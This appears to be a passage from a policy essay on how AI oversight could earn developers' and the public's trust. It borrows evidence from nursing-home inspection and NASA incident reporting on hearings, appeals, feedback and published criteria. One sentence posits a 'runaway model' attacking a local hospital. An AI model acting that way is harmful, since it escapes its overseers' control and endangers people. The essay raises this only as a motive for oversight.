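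O'Neill would be suspicious of all these figures. She prefers to look at what people do, because those who tell pollsters they distrust an industry often keep buying its products. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but she also accepts that behaviour reveals little where people can't opt out. People who distrust a chatbot can stop using it, but they can't opt out of the risk that a runaway model might attack their local hospital. So neither polls nor sales figures are a good measure of trust for the risks that frontier oversight mainly addresses.

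### Which features of a duty affect trust

The evidence is uneven, and most of it comes from other industries.

| Feature | Best evidence | How good it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chance to be heard before officials decide | Directors who felt they had a say ran homes that improved more | Fair: two inspections of 192 homes, but no experiment |
| Limits on how officials can use a report | Aviation workers have sent NASA over two million reports | Fair for individuals, weak for companies |
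| Feedback to those who report | Praise from inspectors went with better compliance; NASA publishes lessons from reports | Fair for praise, weak for other feedback |
| Appeal | Directors who thought mistakes were easy to correct were more satisfied, but their homes did not improve more | Weak |
| Published criteria | No direct test in these studies | Weak, though the argument is good |

Regulators can easily give companies a say. An AI inspector could show a developer the draft findings, let its engineers correct factual mistakes, and record any remaining disagreement. The inspector would still make the decision. A developer shouldn't be able to use this review to delay a warning to the public, so the law should set a short deadline for responses and waive the review in emergencies.

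The evidence for appeals is weak partly because nursing homes seldom used them. Almost half of the directors had no opinion on whether an unfairly treated home could easily get a hearing. Homes in New Jersey rarely challenged a ban on new residents, and an inspector there told Makkai and Braithwaite that one reason was that a home could end the ban itself by fixing the problem. An AI developer ordered to withdraw a model would similarly benefit from a list of what it had to fix. De Mooy asks for such a way to get restrictions lifted, along with written reasons and an appeal to a different government authority. Developers would probably appeal more often than nursing homes did, because far more is at stake when a model is withdrawn than in most nursing home disputes.

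Published criteria may matter even when officials already act fairly. Independent nursing home inspectors gave very similar ratings, yet about a third of directors disagreed that inspection teams were consistent. The directors had no easy way to compare their treatment with anyone else's. AI developers would have the same problem if a regulator kept its criteria secret, though the regulator could publish data on how often two reviewers reach the same result.

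People who report also need to hear what happened next. SB 53 already requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and to send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who reported. It doesn't require the state to update a developer that files an incident report. A short reply, including whether other companies had seen the same fault, would give the developer something useful in return for its candour.

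The public learns little from any of this if every report stays confidential. De Mooy proposes yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, with prompt notice whenever a review led to a restriction. Officials could publish this information without revealing tests or trade secrets. Under her proposal, officials would notify Congress or an inspector general if the statistics stopped appearing, and the scheme would expire after continued lapses unless Congress renewed it.
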